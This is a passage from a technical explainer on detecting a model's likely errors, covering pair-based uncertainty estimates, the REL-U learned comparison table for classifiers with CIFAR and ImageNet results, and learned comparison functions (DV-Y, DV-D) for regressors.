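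After training, the model no longer needs true answers to estimate its own ignorance. It computes p(y), the probability of an answer y, and then p(y | y), the probability of y as the second answer if the first was also y. The estimate is

variance = p(y) · [ p(y | y) − p(y) ].

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the coin is fair and the model gives no probability to it being unfair, seeing one head doesn't change the prediction, so the variance is zero. Now suppose the coin is equally likely to land heads 80% or 20% of the time, and the model has no information about which. Seeing one head makes the 80% coin more likely and raises the model's probability of another head to 0.68. The variance is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the model's 0.5 and the coin's true probability.

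Johnson and colleagues prove that this works whenever the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated. The variance then equals the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one, over inputs that the model treats alike. This gives a confidence interval, so if the variance is 0.002, the true probability is within 0.2 of the model's for at least 95% of such inputs.

The researchers tested the estimate on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images that more than 50 people labelled independently. The model had to predict what fraction of people would choose each category. With so many labels, they could compare each estimate of ignorance with the actual squared distance between the model's probabilities and the human ones. In a harder version, they added categories and scrambled the centre of each image.

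| Method | Estimate | Actual | Estimate, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one network, p(1 − p) | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| the same, with a design made for uncertainty estimates | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The figures are sums over the categories, and the sum of p(1 − p) is the Gini index. The first row therefore shows the result of treating disagreement between a model's draws as a measure of ignorance. The estimate is more than twice the true value on the standard task and four times the true value on the harder one, because it includes the disagreement among people. The ensemble's estimate is too low. Networks that all miss the same pattern will agree with one another, so the estimate is the same for both tasks even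 though the ensemble's actual distance from the human labels nearly triples.

In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The training data included early digits more often than later ones. The researchers measured confidence in a statement y as the ratio p(y) / p(y | y). If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the statement could never be a true answer. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.25 in "Sure, that's six" and 0.53 in "That's an even number".

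The share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally reached about 10,000 when the sampled statement was garbled. The researchers therefore suggest rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction. This rule let through a similar or lower share of false statements than sampling many answers and trusting those in the largest groups of equivalent statements. The task favors the pair method, though, because "six" and "an even number" can both be true, but comparing samples counts them as disagreement.

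A third test used a simulated frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The model learned from experts who always knew where the patch was, but the patch was visible to the model only half the time. Simple imitation would have led it to cross the lake at random when the patch was hidden. With the confidence rule, it rejected those crossings and took paths that were always safe.

All of these estimates assume that the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, which again needs checking. With two true answers per input, the check is possible. For a yes-or-no outcome, code the answers as 1 and 0, and let p be the model's probability of a 1 and q the true one. Then

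E[ (Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p) ] = (q − p)².

With only one answer, the corresponding average is (q − p)² + q(1 − q), which mixes the model's error with noise in the data. Johnson and colleagues use the product to calculate how much to increase the model's stated variances, and they prove that the resulting intervals are valid even if the model is badly calibrated. The guarantee holds on average over inputs like those in the labelled set, and they demonstrated the method with a million pairs.

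Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per input are enough to separate noise from ignorance when uncertainty is measured with the Gini index, though more labels would reveal more about the true distribution. A second label is often hard to get. A company can pay two people to label the same photograph, but a patient's health outcome, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, happens only once. With single labels, a builder can still check which of a model's predictions were right and use that information to learn a comparison function.

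## Learning the comparison function for a classifier

The Gini index weights every pair of categories equally, although classifiers tend to repeat the same few mistakes. Dadalto and colleagues counted a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors on a tuning set and found that 56 of the 244 confused cats with dogs, one of 45 possible pairs. Fifteen pairs were never confused. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a single classifier made 708 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 133 of them between cats and dogs.

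In 2024, Dadalto and colleagues published REL-U ("relative uncertainty"), a method for exploiting such patterns. It learns from a tuning set how much weight to give each pair of categories.

### The score and the objective

REL-U stores the comparison function h as a square table D with one row and one column per category. The entry dᵢⱼ is h(i, j), and has nothing to do with the error measure d used for regressors. If p is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to an input x, the score is

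s(x) = p D pᵀ = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ.

The score s(x) is the diversity coefficient with a learned h. If all off-diagonal entries are 1, the score is the Gini index. The detector flags an input when s(x) exceeds a threshold γ.

To learn D, a builder runs the classifier on the tuning set and separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones. Good weights give wrong predictions high scores and correct ones low scores, so REL-U looks for the D that minimises

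L(D) = (1 − λ) · E[ s(x) | correct ] − λ · E[ s(x) | wrong ],

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of the two groups. As before, h must be non-negative and symmetric, so dᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and dᵢⱼ = dⱼᵢ, and the diagonal entries dᵢᵢ are zero. In addition, the squares of all the entries must add up to at most a constant K. Without this limit there would be no best D, because multiplying a useful table by ten makes L(D) ten times as negative.

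The calculation uses the labels only to check whether each prediction was right. Suppose the classifier splits its probability between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of a frog. The prediction is wrong, so it raises the cat–dog entry, even though the picture shows neither animal.

### Solving for D

For each pair of categories, define

gᵢⱼ = λ · E[ pᵢ pⱼ | wrong ] − (1 − λ) · E[ pᵢ pⱼ | correct ].

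This number is positive if the classifier tends to split its probability between i and j more on wrong predictions than on correct ones, after weighting by λ. Because the score is a weighted sum of the products pᵢpⱼ, the objective simplifies to

L(D) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ.

Minimising L(D) therefore means making the sum of dᵢⱼgᵢⱼ as large as possible. Where gᵢⱼ is negative, any positive weight would reduce the sum, so the best choice is zero. The limit on the squares acts as a budget for the remaining entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when these entries are proportional to gᵢⱼ. The solution is

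dᵢⱼ = max(gᵢⱼ, 0) / Z for i ≠ j, and dᵢᵢ = 0,

where Z is a constant that makes the table use up the whole budget. Dadalto and colleagues reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Z doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, so a builder can leave it out and choose the threshold to match. Learning D then takes only two averages, a subtraction and the removal of negative values.

If no gᵢⱼ is positive, which is always the case at λ = 0, the formula gives a table of zeros and every input gets the same score, so Dadalto and colleagues use the Gini index instead. At λ = 1, the formula ignores the correct predictions. They report that λ values of 0.5 or more work better and that the exact choice matters little.

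They also suggest setting λ to the share of correct predictions in the tuning set, to balance the two groups. But both terms in the objective are already averages, so λ = 0.5 gives the groups equal weight. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, their suggestion would give the wrong predictions 19 times the weight of the correct ones.

### A worked example

Take a classifier with three categories, a tuning set of four examples and λ = 0.5.

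| Probabilities | Prediction | p₁p₂ | p₁p₃ | p₂p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | correct | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | correct | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | wrong | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For categories 1 and 2, the product averages 0.245 on the wrong predictions and 0.045 on the correct ones, so d₁₂ = 0.5 × (0.245 − 0.045) = 0.1. For categories 1 and 3, the averages are 0 and 0.08. The difference is negative, so d₁₃ = 0. No example splits its probability between categories 2 and 3, so d₂₃ is also 0. If we leave out Z, the score of a new input is 2 × 0.1 × p₁p₂.

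| New input | Gini index | REL-U |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0 |
| (0.85, 0.15, 0) | 0.255 | 0.0255 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

REL-U reverses the Gini index's ranking of the first two inputs. It treats a split between categories 1 and 3 as harmless because the only such split in the tuning set came with a correct prediction. One example is weak evidence for that. The Gini index also separates the four tuning examples perfectly, so these examples are no reason to prefer REL-U's ranking. A real tuning set has to be large enough to show that the pattern is not a coincidence.

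### What the learned weights miss

The third input in the table splits its probability evenly between categories 2 and 3, yet scores zero because the tuning set contains no such split. So an entry of zero can mean either that a split is usually harmless or that it never occurred in the tuning set. REL-U does not distinguish between these two cases, so it cannot detect a confusion that is absent from the tuning set.

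The problem grows quickly with the number of categories. Ten categories form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and ImageNet's 1,000 form 499,500. A classifier that is right 79% of the time makes about 1,050 errors on 5,000 images, far fewer than the 4,950 pairs for 100 categories. Real classifiers usually give every category at least a tiny probability, so few products are exactly zero, but the weights for rare confusions depend on very small numbers. Giving every pair a small minimum weight would give unseen splits a positive score, though Dadalto and colleagues mention this only for the case where the whole table would be zero.

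A subtler problem is that the weights reflect how common a confusion is as well as how strongly it signals an error. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are accurate, and it is unsure between cat and dog four times as often as it is equally unsure between car and truck. The average products for cat and dog are then four times as large as those for car and truck, among both correct and wrong predictions, so the cat–dog weight is also four times as large.

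If the learned weight is 4 for the pair "cat" and "dog" and 1 for the pair "car" and "truck", a photograph with probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" scores 2 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.72. One with 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "truck" scores 2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.48. REL-U would flag the cat photograph first. But if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cat prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong and the car prediction has a 40% chance. The Gini index ranks the two correctly. Learned weights can therefore make a detector worse when the classifier's probabilities are already good.

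The score is also limited in its ability to detect confident errors. A prediction with all its probability on one category scores zero under every D, because the only nonzero product of probabilities is multiplied by a zero on D's diagonal. Predictions close to certainty also score low. If the largest entry in D is 1 and the top probability is 0.99, the score can't exceed 0.02, whereas an even split between two categories can score 0.5.

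Dadalto and colleagues say that REL-U can give wrong predictions high uncertainty even when their entropy is low. This is true relative to the scores of other predictions. In the worked example, (0.99, 0.01, 0) has much lower entropy than (0.7, 0, 0.3) but scores 0.002, while the latter scores zero. However, a completely certain prediction always scores zero, whatever the weights.

Allowing positive entries on the diagonal would not solve this. Every "cat" prediction with probability 1 would then receive the same positive score, whether or not the picture showed a cat. REL-U uses only the probabilities, so telling the correct predictions from the wrong ones requires other information, such as the image or the network's internal features.

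### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Dadalto and colleagues tested REL-U with two image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They trained each network in five ways, including standard training, Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and LogitNorm, which stops a network from becoming more confident just by enlarging all its raw scores. They tuned on one part of the test set and evaluated on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits.

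The researchers compared REL-U with the top probability, DOCTOR and ODIN. ODIN also uses the top probability, but first adjusts the image slightly and rescales the network's raw scores by a constant called the temperature. The plain top probability has no settings to tune. For the other three methods, the researchers tuned the temperature and the size of the image adjustment, and for REL-U they also tuned λ.

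The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones. Lower is better.

| Training | Network and dataset | Accuracy | Top probability | ODIN | DOCTOR | REL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| Standard | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Standard | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
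| Standard | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.0 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |
| Mixup | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 54.1 | 38.8 | 24.5 | 37.6 |
| Mixup | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 60.1 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Mixup | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 41.4 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Mixup | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| LogitNorm | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 39.6 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
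| LogitNorm | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| LogitNorm | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| LogitNorm | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 65.5 | 65.4 |

Over all twenty combinations of network, dataset and training method, REL-U did best in eleven, tied with DOCTOR for best in three and was beaten in six. On average, it beat DOCTOR by only about one percentage point. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the DenseNet would misclassify about 600 of 10,000 images. REL-U would miss 110 of these errors and DOCTOR 129, and each would also flag about 470 correct predictions.

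REL-U's results depended heavily on the network. With Mixup on CIFAR-10, it missed 13 percentage points more of the DenseNet's errors than DOCTOR, but 8 points fewer of the ResNet's. ODIN won all four LogitNorm comparisons, and in three of them even the plain top probability beat REL-U. Dadalto and colleagues point out that LogitNorm lowered the networks' accuracy, but the lower accuracy doesn't explain why ODIN did better on the same networks.

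REL-U did best in all four comparisons on networks trained with RegMixUp, which adds blended images to standard training and produced the most accurate networks. On CIFAR-10, REL-U missed 18.2% of the RegMixUp ResNet's errors, compared with 14.1% for standard training. But the RegMixUp network made fewer errors, so only about 53 in 10,000 images would be undetected errors, compared with 65 for standard training. The number of undetected errors is therefore a better basis for choosing between networks than the detector's miss rate alone.

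Averaged over all thresholds, the detectors performed about equally well. For standard training on CIFAR-10, all four had an AUROC of 0.93 on the DenseNet and 0.95 on the ResNet. REL-U's advantage appears mainly when the detector must accept nearly all the correct predictions.

Dadalto and colleagues also used the tuning set to train a small neural network to predict errors from the classifier's internal features. After standard training, it missed between 33.6% and 78.4% of errors across the four combinations, compared with 14.1% to 41.5% for REL-U, and did worse than the plain top probability in all four. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, so it can learn much more complicated patterns than REL-U, but it also has far more numbers to fit (16,384 weights between those two layers alone, compared with 45 free entries in D for ten categories). REL-U's simplicity appears to help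 when labels are scarce, although the test doesn't isolate that effect because the two methods received different information.

REL-U also did slightly better than an ensemble of five networks, which missed between 14.8% and 45.9% of errors. However, the ensemble needs no labels for tuning.

REL-U generally improved with a larger tuning set, especially on CIFAR-100. The researchers tried tuning sets of between 10% and 50% of the 10,000 test images. They say the method needs hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples, compared with hundreds of thousands for methods that retrain the classifier. The number of errors among those examples matters as much as the total, so a very accurate classifier needs a larger tuning set. With 10% of the test images, a classifier with 95.4% accuracy makes only about 46 errors from which to learn 45 weights.

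### The effect of tuning and recalibration

Dadalto and colleagues also ran DOCTOR and REL-U without tuning the temperature or adjusting the images, with λ fixed at 0.5. They then recalibrated each network by choosing the temperature that best matched its predicted probabilities to its accuracy, and ran both detectors again. The table gives the percentage of errors each detector missed when it accepted 95% of correct predictions.

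| Network and dataset | Calibration error, before and after | DOCTOR before | DOCTOR after | REL-U before | REL-U after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 0.01 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.03, 0.01 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 0.01 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.06, 0.04 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 38.9 |
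| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.41, 0.03 | 76.0 | 55.4 | 51.7 | 53.0 |

Before recalibration, REL-U was slightly worse than DOCTOR on all four CIFAR combinations and no better than the plain top probability on three of them. So the learned weights alone don't account for REL-U's success in the main experiment. On the ResNet for CIFAR-10, tuning reduced REL-U's share of missed errors from 26.2% to 14.1%, while DOCTOR's fell from 24.3% to 14.3%.

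Temperature may account for most of this improvement. In further tests, Dadalto and colleagues found that REL-U usually did about as well without image adjustments and that λ had little effect. They argue that temperature belongs to the network and should not count as one of REL-U's settings, but a builder still has to choose it using labelled examples.

On ImageNet, the network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 41 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.41). Recalibration reduced DOCTOR's share of missed errors by more than 20 points but left REL-U's almost unchanged, so REL-U's lead shrank from 24.3 points to 2.4. Fitting a single number thus gave DOCTOR much of the improvement that REL-U had gained from a table with nearly half a million pairs.

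Changing the temperature helps because it can change how inputs rank by uncertainty when there are more than two categories, even though it never changes which category comes first for a given input. Suppose one prediction is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two categories, and another gives 0.64 to one category and 0.04 to each of nine others. Their Gini indices are 0.48 and 0.58. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. The indices become 0.43 and 0.07, so the first prediction is now more uncertain.

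*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) also found little advantage in a more elaborate score once the probabilities were calibrated. Its reliability score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and the top probability and entropy did about as well. Recalibration takes little compute, so it is worth trying before learning a comparison function, although it made both detectors slightly worse on the DenseNet for CIFAR-100.

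### Corrupted images and unfamiliar categories

A detector is often used on inputs unlike those in its tuning set. To test how D handles such inputs, Dadalto and colleagues learned it from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then applied it to images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. At the strongest level of corruption, the networks' accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points on average. The drop was only 3 or 4 points when images were brightened, but 72 points for the ResNet when impulse noise was added.

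With 10% of the test set used for tuning, REL-U's AUROC on the ResNet was higher than DOCTOR's for 14 kinds of corruption, equal for four and lower for one. REL-U averaged 0.78 and DOCTOR 0.75. On the DenseNet, REL-U's AUROC was higher for ten kinds and lower for six, and the two averages differed by 0.01.

Some of the individual gains were large. In fog, REL-U accepted 56% of the ResNet's errors, compared with 78% for DOCTOR. But with Gaussian noise, both methods had an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance, and accepted more than 80% of the errors. So some of what REL-U learns from clean images carries over to corrupted ones, but not enough to make it reliable under severe corruption.

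The researchers also tested whether the detectors could recognise images from categories the classifier had never learned. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, after removing 13 CIFAR-100 categories that resembled those in CIFAR-10, such as "pickup truck" and "wolf". This time the tuning set contained equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so REL-U could learn directly from the kind of input it had to detect. Even so, its AUROC differed from DOCTOR's by less than 0.01. Both scored about 0.91 on the DenseNet and 0.93 on the ResNet.

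These experiments test misclassified images and unfamiliar categories separately, but a deployed classifier can face both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) uses a harder evaluation, in which the detector has to separate correct predictions from both at once.

### Later comparisons and related methods

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) compared REL-U with other detectors on 13 datasets, using CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to the names of the possible categories. REL-U's average AUROC was 0.807, slightly below DOCTOR's 0.816 and the top probability's 0.818. Its average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was slightly better, at 68.6% compared with 71.2% for DOCTOR and 70.6% for the top probability.

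The results varied widely between datasets. REL-U had a higher AUROC than DOCTOR on only four of the 13. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that CLIP classified correctly 35.8% of the time, REL-U reached 0.763 and DOCTOR 0.624. On ImageNet, REL-U reached 0.751 and DOCTOR 0.803. ImageNet's huge number of category pairs might explain that result, but REL-U also scored lower than DOCTOR on CIFAR-10, which has only 45 pairs. Lafon and colleagues used the same REL-U settings on every dataset, including λ = 0.15, although Dadalto and colleagues had found that λ values of at least 0.5 worked better. Tuning REL-U separately for each dataset might have changed the results.

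ViLU trains a small neural network to predict whether CLIP is wrong. The network receives numerical representations of the image, the predicted category's name and the other category names. In the paper that introduced it, ViLU had the best results on all 13 datasets, and its average false positive rate was about 30%, less than half of REL-U's.

This result may not contradict the earlier finding that a small network trained to predict errors did worse than REL-U, because the two networks worked with different classifiers and received different inputs. A version of ViLU that received only the image had an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.787 on ImageNet, where the top probability alone did better. ViLU also needed about 2.5% of the ImageNet data, roughly 32,000 images, to beat the top probability. A trained error predictor may be the better choice when a builder has thousands of labels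 and access to the model's internal representations. REL-U remains an option when the builder has only the probabilities and a smaller tuning set.

Two other papers build similar tables of category pairs for different purposes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions* (2024) estimates how hard each pair of categories is to tell apart across a whole task. Its table is the expected confusion matrix of a classifier that picks categories at random according to their true probabilities. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures which categories a model confuses because of epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to noise in the data. In a medical task with four grades of disease, the strongest confusion was between grade 0 (healthy) and grade 2, which the researchers classed as critical. REL-U's weights can't show this because they combine both sources of confusion and don't account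 for how serious each mistake would be.

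## Learning the comparison function for a regressor

REL-U can store its comparison function in a table because a classifier has a limited number of categories. A regressor's outputs are numbers, and no table could list every pair. Altieri and colleagues therefore train a small neural network as the comparison function, with two possible errors of the same prediction as input.

They measure either the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, or the relative error, which divides the absolute error by the size of the prediction, |f(x)|. For the house priced at 300,000, absolute errors of 10,000 and 30,000 are relative errors of 3.3% and 10%. Relative error suits prices, but it becomes very large when a prediction is close to zero. With either measure, a prediction counts as bad if its error exceeds the tolerance ε.

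### The ideal detector and two approximations

The ideal detector flags an input x when P_B(x), the probability that the prediction is bad, exceeds a threshold γ. Altieri and colleagues prove that no other detector with the same false positive rate catches more bad inputs. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, which implies that the best detector flags the inputs with the highest ratio of p(x | bad) to p(x | good). By Bayes' rule, this ratio is

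[ P_B(x) / (1 − P_B(x)) ] · [ P(good) / P(bad) ].

The second factor is the same for every input and the first increases with P_B(x), so ranking inputs by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by P_B(x).

A builder has to estimate P_B(x), and can start from an estimate of how the true value Y is distributed at x. If F(t) is the estimated probability that Y is at most t, then for the absolute error

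P_B(x) ≈ 1 − F(f(x) + ε) + F(f(x) − ε).

The earlier estimate for the house has a mean of 305,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. With a tolerance of 25,000, the chance of a true price below 275,000 is 6.7% and the chance of one above 325,000 is 15.9%, so P_B is about 23%.

Alternatively, the builder can estimate the distribution of the regressor's error and compute the probability that the error exceeds ε. With perfect estimates, the two approaches would give the same answer, but in practice they pose different estimation problems. An estimator of Y doesn't need the regressor, so the builder can train both at the same time. An estimator of the error can't be trained until the regressor is finished, but it models only a single non-negative number, even if Y has several parts.

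Altieri and colleagues use both approaches as baselines. A learned comparison function has to beat them to be worth the trouble.

### Estimating the distributions

They tried four estimators:

- **Conditional Gaussian (CG)** is the kind of normal distribution in the house example. They averaged ten such models.
- **Simultaneous quantile regression (SQR)** trains a network that takes the input x and a level τ between 0 and 1. The network returns the value that the outcome should fall below with probability τ.
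- **KNIFE** fits a mixture of normal distributions, 256 in these experiments, so the result can have several peaks.
- **RIO** models the regressor's errors as a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar cases have related errors. It serves only as a baseline, and they did not learn a comparison function from its estimates.

SQR learns its quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. If the outcome is y and the network returns q, the loss is τ(y − q) when q is too low and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, the loss for being too low is nine times the loss for being too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when the network returns a value that only 10% of outcomes exceed. To sample from the distribution, a builder picks τ at random between 0 and 1 and takes the network's output as the draw.

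The choice of estimator can matter a great deal. On the wine dataset, with a tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations, the baseline had an AUROC of 94.5% when it used KNIFE to estimate Y and 56.0% when it used CG. This is likely because the true values are whole-number quality scores, so a prediction can be good only if it is close to a whole number. KNIFE can place a narrow peak at each possible score, but the normal distribution used by CG has only one peak.

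### Why the ideal comparison function rewards agreement

Let D₁ and D₂ be two independent draws of the error at x, and let h(u, v) be 1 when both u and v exceed ε and 0 otherwise. The diversity coefficient is then

H(x) = P(D₁ > ε and D₂ > ε) = P(D₁ > ε) · P(D₂ > ε) = P_B(x)².

The middle step holds because the draws are independent. Squaring keeps probabilities in the same order, so the test H(x) > γ² flags the same inputs as P_B(x) > γ. The ideal detector is therefore a diversity detector with this h. For the house, H is about 0.05.

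But this h equals 1 when both draws show a bad error, even if the two errors are identical, so it doesn't measure disagreement in the ordinary sense. A function that measured disagreement about whether the prediction is bad would equal 1 when exactly one of the two errors exceeds ε. Its average is 2P_B(1 − P_B), which makes it a poor detector.

| Probability of a bad error | Both draws bad | Exactly one draw bad |
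|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.095 |

In the last column, a prediction that is almost certainly good and one that is almost certainly bad get the same score, so "diversity" in this method is broader than disagreement.

The ideal detector doesn't strictly need pairs either. If h is half the number of bad errors in the pair, its average is P_B. Pairs are useful because a learned function of two errors can respond to how widely the errors scatter, while a function of one error can only produce an average over single errors.

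When the distribution is only an estimate, the "both bad" function reproduces the baseline's ranking exactly. Altieri and colleagues propose looking for another h that works better with such imperfect estimates.

### DV-Y and DV-D

Their two algorithms differ in what they sample. DV-Y draws possible true values, and DV-D draws possible errors. Otherwise the steps are the same:

1. Train the regressor.
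2. Use the same training data to fit an estimator of the true value's distribution (DV-Y) or the error's distribution (DV-D).
3. Sort the training examples into good and bad, according to whether the regressor's error on each is within ε.
4. For each training input, sample pairs from its estimated distribution. DV-Y converts each draw into an error by measuring its distance from the prediction.
5. Apply h to each pair and average the results to get H(x).
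6. Adjust h to reduce the loss below, then return to step 4.

The loss has the same form as REL-U's objective with λ = 0.5:

L = ½ · (average H over good examples) − ½ · (average H over bad examples).

A more general formula earlier in the paper has the two terms the wrong way round, so minimising it would give good inputs the higher scores. The accompanying explanation and both algorithms match the loss given here.

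The general formula and the algorithms also divide the inputs differently. The formula puts an input in the bad group if its true P_B, which nobody can check, is above the threshold. The algorithms group each input by its one outcome in the training data, so an input with a 30% chance of a bad error lands in the good group 70% of the time.

The comparison function is a network with four hidden layers of 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. An ordinary network g might give different results for (u, v) and (v, u), so Altieri and colleagues run it in both orders and take the average:

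h(u, v) = ½ · [ g(u, v) + g(v, u) ].

If g(10, 30) is 0.2 and g(30, 10) is 0.6, h is 0.4 in either order.

To score a new input, the detector samples from its estimated distribution, averages h over the pairs and flags the input if the average exceeds γ. The network h does not receive x, so its only information about the input comes from the sampled errors.

Altieri and colleagues typically used 20,000 random draws to estimate H for each input. Even so, training h takes fairly little compute because the network has only two inputs. Their 25 passes through the data take about half a minute to a minute on one graphics processor for their smallest dataset, with 308 examples, and 16 to 40 minutes for the largest, with 11,934. A builder who changes the tolerance has to train h again because the good and bad groups change, whereas the baselines only require recomputing a probability.

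### The best comparison function is on or off

Altieri and colleagues leave the search for h to the network, but a formula for the best h follows from the loss. Let p(u | x) be the estimated probability density of an error u at input x. Define G(u, v) as the average of p(u | x) · p(v | x) over the good training examples, and B(u, v) as the same average over the bad ones. These show how often each group produces the pair (u, v). The loss then becomes

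L = ½ ∫∫ h(u, v) · [ G(u, v) − B(u, v) ] du dv.

Each value of h appears once, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on h. The loss is therefore linear in h, and the best value for each pair can be chosen separately. If the only limit is that h must lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is

h(u, v) = 1 where B(u, v) > G(u, v), and 0 where B(u, v) < G(u, v).

The function h should be 1 for pairs that bad inputs produce more often than good ones, and 0 for the rest. It is automatically symmetric, because G and B don't depend on the order of the two errors. Its values are all 0 or 1 because each has its own limit, whereas REL-U's weights take intermediate values because its limit applies to the sum of their squares.

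A trained network will only approximate this. Its output changes smoothly from one pair to the next, and 25 passes over the training data may not minimize the loss. Altieri and colleagues also choose the learning rate by the AUROC on a validation set rather than by the loss.

### Correcting a poor estimate

Suppose the tolerance is 10, and half the inputs are safe and half are risky. On safe inputs, the true errors are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so none are bad. On risky inputs, they are spread evenly between 0 and 16, so 37.5% are bad. Now suppose the estimator halves every error, giving a range of 0 to 4 for safe inputs and 0 to 8 for risky ones. The baseline then estimates P_B as zero for every input, so its AUROC is 50%.

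Learning h can fix this. The bad group contains only risky inputs, while about 62% of the good group is safe. Both errors are at most 4 in every pair at safe inputs, but in only a quarter of pairs at risky ones, so such pairs are more common in the good group. All other pairs come from risky inputs and are more common in the bad group. The best h is therefore 0 when both errors are at most 4, and 1 otherwise. This correctly ranks risky inputs, which score 0.75, above safe ones, which score 0. The AUROC rises to 81%, the same as the ideal detector's. It can't be higher because most predictions on risky inputs are good.

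Something similar may have happened on kin8nm, a dataset about a simulated robot arm. With a tolerance of 0.8 standard deviations, only 1.1% of test inputs were bad. The baseline that used SQR to estimate the errors had an AUROC of 50.0% in all ten test runs. This would happen if the estimated P_B were zero for every input. DV-D used the same estimates and reached 77.4%.

Other weak baselines also improved a lot, but each time a baseline with a better-suited estimator still did better:

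| Dataset and tolerance | Estimator | Its baseline | With learned h | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin8nm, 0.8 | SQR, errors | 50.0 | 77.4 | 86.9 |
| concrete, 0.6 | SQR, errors | 57.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| naval, 0.175 | KNIFE, true values | 56.9 | 79.6 | 93.9 |

The figures are AUROCs in percent. They suggest that a learned h can make up for much of an estimator's weakness, but that a builder should first look for a better estimator.

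Some errors remain whatever h is, because two inputs with the same estimated distribution of errors always get the same score. The wine dataset appears to be such a case. To catch 90% of the bad predictions, the baseline that used CG to estimate Y had to flag 82% of the good ones. With the learned h, it had to flag 84%. If the normal distribution contains no information about which predictions lie near a whole number, learning h can't add it.

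Learning h can make the ranking worse even when the estimates are right. Suppose that 80% of inputs always have tiny errors. Another 10%, group A, have errors just within the tolerance half the time and beyond it the other half. The last 10%, group B, have tiny errors 40% of the time and errors beyond the tolerance 60% of the time. Two tiny errors are the only pair more common among good examples than bad ones, so the best h under the loss is 0 for that pair and 1 for every other. Inputs in group A then score 1 and those in group B score 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, although group B is riskier. The baseline would rank them correctly. The loss favors the h with the widest gap between the average scores of good and bad examples, which isn't always the h that ranks inputs best.

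### The cost of reusing the training data

REL-U learns from a separate tuning set. DV-Y and DV-D reuse the regressor's training examples, which saves data. This is risky because a regressor usually makes smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones, since it has fitted some of their noise.

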